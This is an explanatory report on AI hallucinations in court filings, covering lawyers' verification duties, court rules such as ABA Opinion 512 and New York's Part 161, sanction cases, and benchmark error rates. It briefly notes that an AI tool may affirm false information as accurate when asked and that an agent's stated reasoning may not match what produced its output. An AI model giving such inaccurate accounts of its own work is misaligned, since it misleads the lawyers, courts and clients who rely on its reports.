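# Lawyer verification and tool transparency as safeguards for AI-assisted legal work

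## How AI agents do legal work and where errors enter

Legal AI tools are programs that search case law, sort documents and draft legal text. Lawyers and people who go to court without a lawyer both use them. Most of the tools run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The simplest form is a chatbot, which answers questions the user types. Vendors (companies that sell legal AI tools, whether or not they built the underlying model) now also sell AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, such as searching, selecting and drafting, without a person directing each step.

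All of these tools sometimes produce hallucinations, which are claims that are invented or that their source does not support. Courts and bar regulators mostly answer that the lawyer must verify the work by checking it against sources independent of the tool before relying on it. Critics of that answer also want tool transparency, which means that the tool or its vendor discloses the sources, the scope of the search, the steps taken, known error rates and version changes.

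On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. Opposing counsel told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). In a letter to the judge on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted "inaccurate citations and other errors", including AI hallucinations. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* reports 42 AI fabrications, though the letter's wording allows that some of the errors were human mistakes.

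Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge that its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies and that a second review had also missed the false citations, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. The letter did not name the AI program. The firm was considering better training and review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026), so the remedy, like the failures the firm reported, concerned the work of people.

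### From prediction to action

A language model is trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. To write an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Legal citations have a regular form, with two party names, a volume, an abbreviation for the law report, a page and a year. A model that has processed thousands of them can produce a citation in this form even if the case does not exist, because the process does not include looking it up. Citations to famous decisions tend to be correct because they appear so often in the training text. An Ontario tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 over a legal argument drafted with the chatbot Grok. Engadget quotes the tribunal's description of such a model as "strongly predisposed to giving an answer — any answer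 — rather than admitting ignorance".

A tool that uses retrieval turns the question into a search, runs it over a database of judgments or client files, and pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input. The model then writes its answer, usually with links to the passages. Citations taken from the database refer to real documents, so invented ones become rarer. But the model still writes by prediction. The search may return the wrong passages, and the model may misstate the right ones or fill gaps in them from its training. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test in which research systems with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

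Most of the large AI companies' new legal products rely on retrieval. Google began previewing Gemini Enterprise for Legal with four large firms in late August 2026, three months after Anthropic released what it now calls Claude Legal Solutions. Both products use connectors to retrieve material from outside legal databases. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a connector to CourtListener, its free collection of court records, for people who already use a general AI assistant.

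An agent works in a loop. The model writes a plan and then a command, such as a search. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command, until the document is finished. In *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, Walker describes agents that fetch a document, analyse it, pass the result to a second agent and trigger a further action without human involvement. He contrasts a badly drafted clause that a lawyer reads before it leaves the office with one that an agent writes into the contract and emails to the client. The same loop could end in a court filing. Walker expects most legal teams to start with smaller jobs, such as retrieving a precedent or posting a draft answer for a colleague to review.

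### An example: 100,000 documents and a memo

Suppose a buyer sues a supplier over late deliveries. The contract allows damages only if the buyer gave the supplier written notice of the delay within 30 days. The buyer's lawyers hold 100,000 company documents: emails, letters, chat messages, minutes and several versions of the contract. They ask an agent to find the documents relevant to whether the buyer gave notice and draft a memo on that question, citing case law. Errors can enter this work at five points.

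The agent has to turn "bears on notice" into criteria it can apply. If it looks only for letters to the supplier about delay, it will miss a chat message in which the plant manager tells the supplier's salesman that the production line has stopped. Whether that message counts as written notice is a legal question, perhaps the central one in the case, and the agent has decided it before any lawyer looks at it.

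An agent can search only the sources someone has connected it to. The documents collected for a case may not include the messages on a former employee's phone, and old letters may be scanned images with no searchable text. The best case-law database may require a subscription that the tool lacks. A list of results looks the same with or without these gaps.

Errors can enter when the agent selects which documents to keep. Suppose its searches return 4,000 of 100,000 documents and it keeps 60. An email headed "Thursday lunch", with one line about the missing parts at the bottom, could easily rank too low to be kept. Wrongly dropping a document is worse than wrongly keeping one, which takes a lawyer only a minute to read. The dropped document may be the one that decides the case, and it stays among the 99,940 that the agent didn't keep.

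Errors can enter when an agent reads documents. It might summarize an internal email that reads "we should send them notice by Friday" as the buyer sending notice on Friday. Or it might take a 14-day period from an early draft when the signed contract allows 30. Walker warns in particular about this second kind of error, because one superseded clause in a firm's bank of precedents can spread errors across dozens of matters.

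When an agent writes the memo, it may cite a case that does not exist, or cite a real one for a point it does not support. Other errors are harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Harvey, a legal AI vendor, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that a Washington state judge received a filing that, by her account, a chatbot wrote. It cited the law accurately, but none of that law had anything to do with the case.

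Mistakes made early carry through to the end. If the agent starts with too narrow an idea of what counts as notice, the memo can wrongly conclude that the buyer never gave notice, even if every citation is sound and every other sentence is true.

### Errors of commission and omission

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules and guidance on AI, sorts the errors of AI drafting into two kinds. An error of commission is a mistake in the output, such as a false citation or a misstated holding. An error of omission leaves out something that should be there, such as a controlling case or a relevant document. A reader can check the first kind against the record, but Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot be enough to catch omissions, even in principle, because nothing on the page shows what is missing and the only way to find it is to redo the work.

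This is right about the case law in the memo but too strong for the documents. The 100,000 documents are a fixed collection, so the buyer's lawyers can read a random sample of those the agent discarded and estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that were relevant. Litigators already use this kind of measure with technology-assisted review (TAR), software that sorts a fixed collection into relevant and not relevant for disclosure. They also estimate its recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Williams himself distinguishes TAR from a generated memo because TAR works on a closed set with a known total, whereas no sample of a memo represents the rest. The agent in the example both sorts documents and writes a memo in one run.

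The safeguards cover different parts of that run. In verification, the buyer's lawyers open each cited judgment in a law database and each cited email in the original. In interrogation, they question the agent itself about its criteria, reasons, doubts and omissions, for instance by asking which documents it nearly kept. The agent replies with stated reasoning, an account that the model generates in the same way as the memo and that may differ from what actually produced the selection. An action log, by contrast, is the software's record of the searches, files and steps, made as they happen. If the agent never opened the folder of chat messages, the lawyers can learn this from a complete log but not from checking the memo's citations, however carefully they do it.

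The aim of these safeguards is appropriate reliance, which automation researchers define as accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams notes that people can measure this with two rates: how often users accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. Both are needed because a lawyer who rejects everything scores perfectly on the second but gains nothing from the tool.

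### How common the tools and the errors are

Surveys of AI adoption differ in their questions and respondents, but reported use is rising. Williams cites one in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose within a year from 14% to 26% in 2025, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at about 40% in 2026. Nearly half of the law-firm respondents reported no AI policy, and most had received no training. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks reports, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms for the summer) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% the year before. More than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey had used at least one AI tool. None of these figures separates the use of agents from the use of chatbots.

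The usual source on errors is the database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The best known is still *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an entry normally requires that a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed.

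The trend reversed during 2026. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), a July article for the Maryland State Bar Association, described a "rapid acceleration" in the American entries, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025 and 668 in less than seven months of 2026. Robert's later figures, which cover the whole database, fall from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The latest numbers may still grow as more decisions come to light. These counts cannot show whether the error rate rose or fell, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts receive.

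According to Hicks, more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves. Langham's American figures for 2026 show 405 self-represented litigants, 256 lawyers, four judges and two expert witnesses. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that a separate database in Australia attributes 81% of 295 cases of AI misuse to people without a lawyer. A rule that lawyers must check the work offers no protection when litigants represent themselves, unless the court puts the same duty on them.

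The database also contains little information about omissions. The company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in the American cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. All three categories cover what a filing says, not what it leaves out. A brief that misses the controlling authority may lose without any judge writing a decision about hallucination. Most entries also don't identify the AI product. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 587 American entries involving lawyers and found that 466 did not name it.

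### Who should catch the errors

Much of the profession holds that the lawyer's check is enough. Langham tells lawyers to assume that any AI system will invent precedents and to treat its work as a draft from a clerk on their first day. The rule is attractive because it needs no cooperation from vendors and applies to every product, including those nobody has identified. It also leaves responsibility with the person who signs, who already answers for the work of junior colleagues. Sullivan & Cromwell had this rule but people there did not follow it, and the rule's defenders can fairly call that a failure of discipline. The plant manager's chat message is harder for them to explain, because a lawyer could carefully check every line of the memo and never learn that the message exists.

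Others want the law to require AI tools to be transparent. Their main premise comes from Williams, who argues that under the rules, lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do, but nobody has published how often the tools fail at legal work, how badly, or how detectably, so evaluation falls to those least able to do it. Williams himself looks to computer scientists for this evidence and does not propose a statute for vendors. Engadget knows of no independent audit of the Google or Anthropic legal products comparable to earlier tests of research tools. It also found no method for tracing citations to primary sources on the page where SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertises Grok for legal work. The practical objection is that disclosure helps only if someone reads it and can act on it, and a lawyer cannot tell from a published error rate which sentence of a memo is false.

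A third view is that both safeguards are necessary, in proportions that depend on the task. Hicks matches each type of mistake with what catches it: a lookup tool for invented cases, careful reading for misstated ones, a citator (a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision) for bad law, and a lawyer who knows the client for weak arguments. Her list covers faults in a finished text, where human checking is the main safeguard. In the notice dispute, those checks would cover the memo's case law. To judge the selection from the 100,000 documents and decide where to look again, the buyer's lawyers would also need to know which folders the agent searched and by what criteria.

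## What courts and bar rules require of lawyers

Courts and regulators have mostly responded to AI errors by applying duties that lawyers already had. In the United States, each state has rules of professional conduct on matters such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the licence to practise. Courts also have rules of procedure, and a judge can fine a lawyer who breaks those or remove the lawyer from the case. Both sets of rules apply to a brief whether a person or an AI agent wrote the first draft.

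*Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, usually called Formal Opinion 512, is the best-known account of how the conduct rules apply to AI. The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national association of lawyers, published it in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state adopts and enforces its own rules. Its guidance starts with the choice of tool, before the lawyer has any output to check.

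### Understanding the tool

The ABA committee expects lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific GAI technology" that they use (GAI means generative AI), but not to become experts in AI. Lawyers can rely on someone who knows the tool for this understanding, and have to keep it up to date as the tool changes. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) sets the lower standard that anyone who uses generative AI in a case should have a basic understanding of its capabilities, limits and risks.

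A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases has mostly met the Australian standard. The American standard is harder to meet because it concerns the particular product a lawyer uses. In the dispute over late deliveries, the buyer's lawyers would need to know which case-law database their agent searches, whether it can read scanned letters and how often it misses relevant documents. They can test some of this themselves, but they depend on the vendor for the rest.

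Judges no longer excuse lawyers for not knowing that AI can invent authorities. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal believed a lawyer who said he had not known this, but fined him anyway because newspapers, earlier decisions and the state bar's guidance had covered the problem for about two years. Nine months later, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi did not believe a lawyer who claimed she had never heard of a hallucinated case.

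Opinion 512 calls for "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" of a tool's output and says that lawyers "may not abdicate their responsibilities by relying solely on a GAI tool" for work that needs professional judgment. On supervision, it tells managers to set clear policies and train their staff. It contains no rule that a lawyer who cannot explain a tool's output cannot supervise the tool, although some commentators credit it with one. The explanations it discusses are ones that lawyers owe to clients, for example about the risks of entering a client's confidential information into a tool.

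The commentators' rule might still be a fair inference from the opinion, depending on what "explain" means. Lawyers have to be able to defend the arguments they put to a court, and they can learn to do so by reading the cases, without knowing why the model picked them. If the rule requires lawyers to know how the model arrived at its answer, almost none could comply, yet the committee clearly meant to let lawyers use these tools.

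### How much to check, and against what

Opinion 512 lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. Its main example is a lawyer who has AI summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts in full, and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read all the others. The committee also thought that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has used it before with good results.

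The contract example is sensible as long as the remaining contracts resemble the tested ones and the vendor has not changed the model since the test. The allowance for legal tools looks weaker now, because research systems built for lawyers also hallucinate, and both tools that produced false citations in *Withers* were legal products.

Judges require the same verification for every citation in a court filing. The California Court of Appeal held in *Noland* that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whatever its source. In March 2026 a federal appeals court took the same position in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, where two lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court fined each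 lawyer $15,000 without expressly finding that AI was to blame.

These two standards are compatible if they apply to different work. The buyer's lawyers may check a sample of the agent's email summaries while they are learning about the case. Before they cite a judgment to the court, one of them must read it.

Lawyers must also check AI output against a source other than AI. In *Ayinde* (2025), the leading English decision, the High Court held that lawyers who do research with AI must check it against authoritative sources before relying on it. One reason, according to the Federal Court of Australia, is that an AI tool may confirm that its information is accurate when asked, even if the information is false.

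The Australian judges' guidance also covers much more than citations. The person responsible for a document prepared with AI should have confirmed that the cited cases exist and support the point, that the cited evidence exists and is likely to be admissible, and that the chronology is accurate. Lists of documents for the other side must meet the court's rules on discovery. This is one of the few places where a court's guidance on AI covers errors of omission, because an incomplete list can break those rules even if every entry is correct.

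Opinion 512 also covers omissions, listing failure to cite controlling authority among the errors lawyers should correct before filing. But the ABA's model rule on honesty towards courts requires lawyers to disclose an adverse controlling case only if they know of it, and a lawyer who relies on an agent that missed the case doesn't. The general duty of competence still applies, though a judge would find a breach of it much harder to spot than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

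### Noland: the brief that nobody read

The California Court of Appeal published its decision in Sylvia Noland's case as a warning, because 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in her lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the Los Angeles property owners she had worked for over unpaid wages and commission, lost without a trial and appealed. The court called the appeal unremarkable in most respects and said it would not normally have published the decision.

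Only a few of the cases cited in the brief were wholly invented, so a tool that confirms whether a case exists would have passed most of the citations. The brief quoted one real decision on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment (judgment without a trial), but that decision never mentions summary judgment. It quoted another on "frivolous litigation tactics", but that decision concerns an estate agent's liability for legal fees and contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics".

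The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the judges that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions, so only AI had checked them.

He argued that the errors were isolated and that the underlying points of law were sound. The judges rejected both claims and added that finding real authority for an argument was his job, not theirs. They fined him $10,000, which they called conservative because he had shown remorse and had not meant to deceive anyone. He also had to give his client a copy of the decision, and the court sent another to the state bar.

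His opponents asked for all their legal fees for the appeal. The court refused because they had not alerted it to the false citations, which they seemed to have learned of only from the court's own order, and because they had filed no sworn statement of the fees. It did award them the ordinary costs of an appeal, which are smaller.

So *Noland* gives lawyers a financial reason to check the other side's citations, but it does not establish that they must. It is hard to tell how much the first reason mattered, because the missing statement might have been enough to defeat the request. Later courts seem to be going further. The ABA Journal reports that April Dawson, a law school dean who has followed these decisions since *Noland*, sees courts increasingly using "stronger language" about lawyers who miss an opponent's false citations.

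Opposing lawyers are well placed to make this check, since they have to read the cited cases anyway to answer them. They found the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell bankruptcy case, but in *Noland* nobody found the errors until the judges looked.

### Signing the document

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing personally certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Judges compare that inquiry with what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good faith is not a defence. The rule also applies to people without a lawyer.

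New York's new rule on AI, Part 161, has been in force since 1 June 2026. It sets a statewide policy that courts should neither ban AI in the preparation of papers nor make people disclose its use. The rule's text, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), also has an appendix with a model rule that each court may adopt. Under the model rule, lawyers and parties who use AI must understand it, review their papers and keep fictitious citations out of them. Some summaries present these duties as part of Part 161 itself, including the NY Daily Record (2026) on understanding AI and avoiding fictitious citations, and a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) on the duty to review.

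In a court that has adopted the model rule, anyone who signs a paper certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated material. The rule does not mention real cases that a brief misdescribes or omits. For those, and in courts without the model rule, lawyers still have the older duties not to make frivolous arguments or false statements of fact.

Other states are also changing their rules. Florida's Supreme Court revised its requirements for everyone who signs court papers, effective 15 June 2026. According to the NY Daily Record, the court had not published the changes for comment beforehand, so it opened a 75-day comment period on 28 May that was still running when they took effect. California and Texas have proposed rules on verifying citations. California's are part of its AI amendments to the rules of professional conduct, which were open for public comment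 until 4 May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials*. Such amendments bind lawyers only once the state's Supreme Court approves them.

### Withers: a policy that a partner ignored

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer who sponsored the other's admission to the court. In late 2025 both sides filed briefs citing cases that the judge, Sharion Aycock, could not find, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. She ordered all four lawyers to appear and explain themselves, and they admitted that the citations came from AI and that nobody had checked them.

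The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. The firm had acquired legal research software built to cover the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. She had never had another case in Mississippi but used the software anyway. When the judge raised this at the hearing, she changed her account and said the tool was supposed to produce results for the whole region.

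Her firm adopted a policy in 2025 requiring its lawyers to verify the software's output independently. Most of the training courses she attended that year also covered AI. The judge found it "particularly egregious" that a partner had ignored the policy, and treated this as evidence of bad faith.

Withers's lead lawyer worked alone and had no AI policy. She had used a drafting program called First Drafts for about six months, in this and other cases. The two local lawyers had not known their colleagues were using AI. Withers's local lawyer had discussed the drafts but had not looked up the citations. The city's local lawyer had let the lead lawyer add his signature to filings he never read.

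On 8 June 2026 Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and reported them to the bar authorities. She barred the two lead lawyers from appearing in her district for two years, and fined the city's lead lawyer $3,500 and Withers's $2,500. The local lawyers paid $1,000 each. The court had already cancelled the trial, which was due to start in March, and the clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers. If Withers neither found one nor chose to represent himself, the judge would dismiss his case.

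Policies had failed at other firms too, including Sullivan & Cromwell. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow over false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the judge cited the firm's repeated internal warnings and controls as a reason a fine and a reprimand would not be enough. In both the Alabama and Mississippi cases, the policy failed to prevent the error and led to a harsher penalty.

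These cases are a biased sample, because when a policy works, someone corrects the brief before it leaves the office and no judge hears of it. Still, they show a weakness in the Texas policy, which relied on the lawyer using the tool to check her own work, and nothing stopped her from filing if she hadn't. A firm could have a second person open every cited case before filing. That would probably have caught the errors in *Withers*, although Sullivan & Cromwell's second review missed the ones in its motion.

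In *Ayinde*, which joined two cases, the English High Court similarly concluded that guidance alone was not enough. In one case, a barrister had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed the guidance. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on procedure in the English civil courts, later set up a working group on whether the use of AI in court documents needs its own rules.

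Penalties range widely in all these countries. The English judges listed public criticism, orders to pay costs, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The Federal Court of Australia warns of adverse costs orders and professional consequences. The US federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers on 3 June 2026 in *LNU v. Blanche*, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

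### Telling the court about AI

Courts disagree about whether to require lawyers to disclose AI use. The New York State Unified Court System decided against requiring disclosure, reasoning that lawyers' duties of accuracy are the same with or without AI. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* describes a drafting committee that also thought disclosure unnecessary, though its proposal would let judges ask about AI later, for instance when a citation looks invented.

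Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use may not achieve its purpose of helping busy judges and opponents decide which filings to check first. A lawyer who files false citations out of carelessness may be just as careless about a disclosure form. And as AI spreads into ordinary word processors and search engines, nearly every filing would carry the same notice, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

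AI can undermine evidence even if it introduces no factual error, because a witness statement is supposed to contain what the witness remembers, and an expert's report the expert's own reasoning. The Federal Court of Australia therefore requires disclosure when AI has summarized or analysed the information on which a witness relies, and when it has made images or recordings for the court. The notice must appear at the start of the document and identify where and how the person used AI. For other documents, disclosure is required only if the court asks for it. A second national court, the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, has set out its own principles for AI in *FCFCOA Practice Direction*.

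The Australian judges also require everyone in a case to be able to tell the court which AI they used, how and for what purpose. This requirement may matter more than the notices. A lawyer who asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph can easily meet it, but the buyer's lawyers, whose agent ran hundreds of searches over 100,000 documents, could give a full answer only with something like an action log.

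### The argument for making the lawyer responsible

All these rules place the duty on the person who files the document. Defenders of this approach point first to accountability, because one identifiable person signs and the court can question, fine or suspend that person. Judge Aycock quoted an earlier decision that nobody can outsource the duty to technology or delegate it to co-counsel. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have less reason to check it, and a client harmed by a false citation might have to work out which of several companies was at fault.

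This is a good reason to keep the lawyer responsible, but knowing who answers for an error doesn't ensure that anyone can find it. In *Withers*, four people had signed and each bore full responsibility, yet none of them opened the cases. The local lawyers in particular seem to have assumed that someone else had done so. Holding the lawyer accountable also doesn't rule out imposing duties on vendors, just as a surgeon's liability doesn't excuse the maker of a faulty instrument.

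Lawyers also know the matter. The buyer's lawyers have read the contract and spoken to the plant manager, so they can see that a chat message to the supplier's salesman might count as written notice. A vendor selling the same product to thousands of firms cannot make that judgment. The lawyers can make it only once they have seen the message, though their knowledge of the matter may also suggest where else to look.

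A third argument is that general duties outlast particular technologies. Rule 11 is decades older than ChatGPT, and the judges in *Whiting* could apply the duty to read citations without deciding whether AI had been involved. A statute that prescribed tests for today's chatbots might be obsolete before it took effect. The Federal Court of Australia says its own guidance leaves out much of the detail because the technology changes too fast.

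The phrase "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" has lasted partly because it leaves open what counts as reasonable. For a citation, it clearly means opening the case and reading it, but it has no settled meaning yet for an agent's selection of 60 documents out of 100,000. Judges will have to decide what inquiry such a selection requires based on what was possible at the time, including what the tool allowed the lawyer to see.

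The fourth argument is confidentiality. Lawyers must protect their clients' information, and outsiders would need access to that information to check an agent's work on a case. Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the client's contract with the firm is not enough. Singapore's Ministry of Law published a guide to generative AI for the legal sector in March 2026, and its earlier draft included confidentiality as one of three principles, alongside professional ethics and transparency. The Australian rules also protect the opponent's documents. A party that receives them through the court may use them only for that case, and could break this obligation even with a closed AI tool if the tool's output were later used for another purpose.

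The duty of confidentiality rules out some forms of outside checking but few forms of tool transparency. A vendor can publish error rates measured on public judgments or invented files, and announce a change of model, without exposing any client. An action log from a real case would contain confidential information, but it can stay with the firm, and the lawyers who need it are already entitled to see everything in it.

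### Whether sanctions make lawyers more careful

American entries in Charlotin's database multiplied in 2025, while judges were imposing more and heavier sanctions. This increase does not show that sanctions fail to deter, because the number of entries depends on how many filings involve AI, how many of those contain false citations and how many of the false citations someone notices.

The number of known cases of false citations can rise even as lawyers become more careful. Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, that 5% contain a false citation, and that courts or opponents notice half of these. That makes 25 known cases. The next year, lawyers file 3,000 such briefs and only 3% contain a false citation, but courts and opponents are more alert and notice two-thirds of them, which makes 60 known cases. These numbers are invented, but use of AI and attention to false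 citations have both grown. Decisions like *Noland* should push the count up further because they give opponents a reason to look.

The fall in the worldwide figures during 2026 is equally ambiguous. It could mean that sanctions have begun to work or, as Charlotin believes, that models and tools have improved.

Individual cases are more informative about why a lawyer might not be deterred. Withers's lead lawyer apologized to Judge Aycock in January 2026. In March the lawyer filed two documents that again contained invented authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. A public hearing had not changed how she worked, but Judge Aycock had not yet imposed any penalty, so the case is evidence about the effect of embarrassment, not of fines or suspension.

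The city's lead lawyer broke her firm's policy even though her training courses had covered the risks. Checking takes time that the tool was supposed to save, and a lawyer who has skipped it several times without trouble may come to think it unnecessary.

Sanctions, if they deter lawyers at all, probably deter them most from citing invented cases, because anyone with a law database can expose one in a minute. A lawyer whose AI agent overlooks a controlling decision is far less likely to be penalized.

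To test deterrence better, researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from each year since 2023 instead of relying on errors that someone happened to notice. They could then look up every citation and compare the share that are false from year to year. Many court filings are public, so researchers would not need the cooperation of vendors or law firms. They would learn whether the rate of false citations had gone up or down, but they would still have trouble separating the effect of sanctions from that of better tools.

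## Checking what the output says

The California Court of Appeal told lawyers to read every case they cite. A lawyer doing this is looking for several kinds of errors in what the output says, and some take much longer to find than others. The output may cite a case that does not exist, misquote a real one, rely on a decision that a later court has overturned, or cite a valid decision for a point it never made.

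### Four checks on a citation

Suppose the memo on late deliveries claims that an informal message can count as written notice. It cites a decision in support, with a quotation and a page number.

To find out whether the case exists, the lawyer types its volume and page into a law database and compares the name that comes up with the name in the memo. This takes about a minute. The name matters because a model can attach the wrong one to a real reference. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" whose volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

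A free database can confirm that a case exists, but a failed search does not prove that the case is invented. A CourtListener lookup missed 132 genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' test material. Commercial services cover more, but some charge up to $100 per search, which is a serious obstacle for people without a lawyer. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian decision described the check as "a simple search on CanLII".

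The lawyer checks a quotation by searching the judgment for the quoted words, which takes seconds if the text is electronic. Confirming the page number can be harder, because official page numbers often come from commercial publishers and free copies may lack them. An exact quotation can still mislead if the words come from a dissenting judge or from the court's summary of an argument it rejected, so the lawyer also has to read the surrounding paragraphs.

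To check whether the decision is still good law, the lawyer needs a citator, which CourtListener does not have. The lawyer also needs to interpret the citator's result, since a later court may have overruled the case on one point but not on the point the memo relies on. Statutes go out of date too. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI models on Indian law and found that they handled settled contract principles and older cases with confidence but had trouble with recent changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%. One likely reason is that the training text contains decades of writing about the old rule and only a few years about the new one.

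The slowest check is whether the case supports the proposition. The cited court may have accepted an email as written notice only because the contract in that case defined "writing" to include email. If the buyer's contract has no such definition, the case gives little support to the claim about a chat message, even though it exists, the quotation is exact and no later court has disturbed it. The lawyer can discover this only by reading the decision and comparing it with the contract, which takes a few minutes for a short decision but could take an hour for a long one.

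Citing a real authority for something it does not support is a common error. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included this error.

### How often research tools err

Law librarians still quote a hallucination rate of 17% to 33% for research tools, but this range is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from a test of the 2024 versions of products from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The rate is the share of questions on which a tool hallucinated, not the share of citations that were false. Demir adds that general-purpose models did worse in another test, hallucinating at least 58% of the time.

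Lawyers still need to check AI output, even though retrieval has improved. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings conceded that propositions in them came, unchecked, from an AI tool in Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters product.

*VLAIR* (2025) is a more recent independent test by the benchmarking company Vals AI. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions with any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing where each came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

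The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, though they scored six points higher for their sources. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to a press release for Alexi on Business Wire. The AI products beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points. Nearly every participant did much worse on the 14 questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

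The graders could give partial credit, and they had reference answers to compare with, so an answer could lose points for leaving something out. An accuracy score of 80% therefore does not mean that one answer in five contained a hallucination. Vals AI thinks the penalty for omissions may have hurt the lawyers, who wrote more briefly than the machines. Unlike in ordinary research, nobody could ask follow-up questions.

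The benchmark also has a selection problem. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so a vendor that expects a poor result can leave. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

Many people draft with a general chatbot instead of a research product. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

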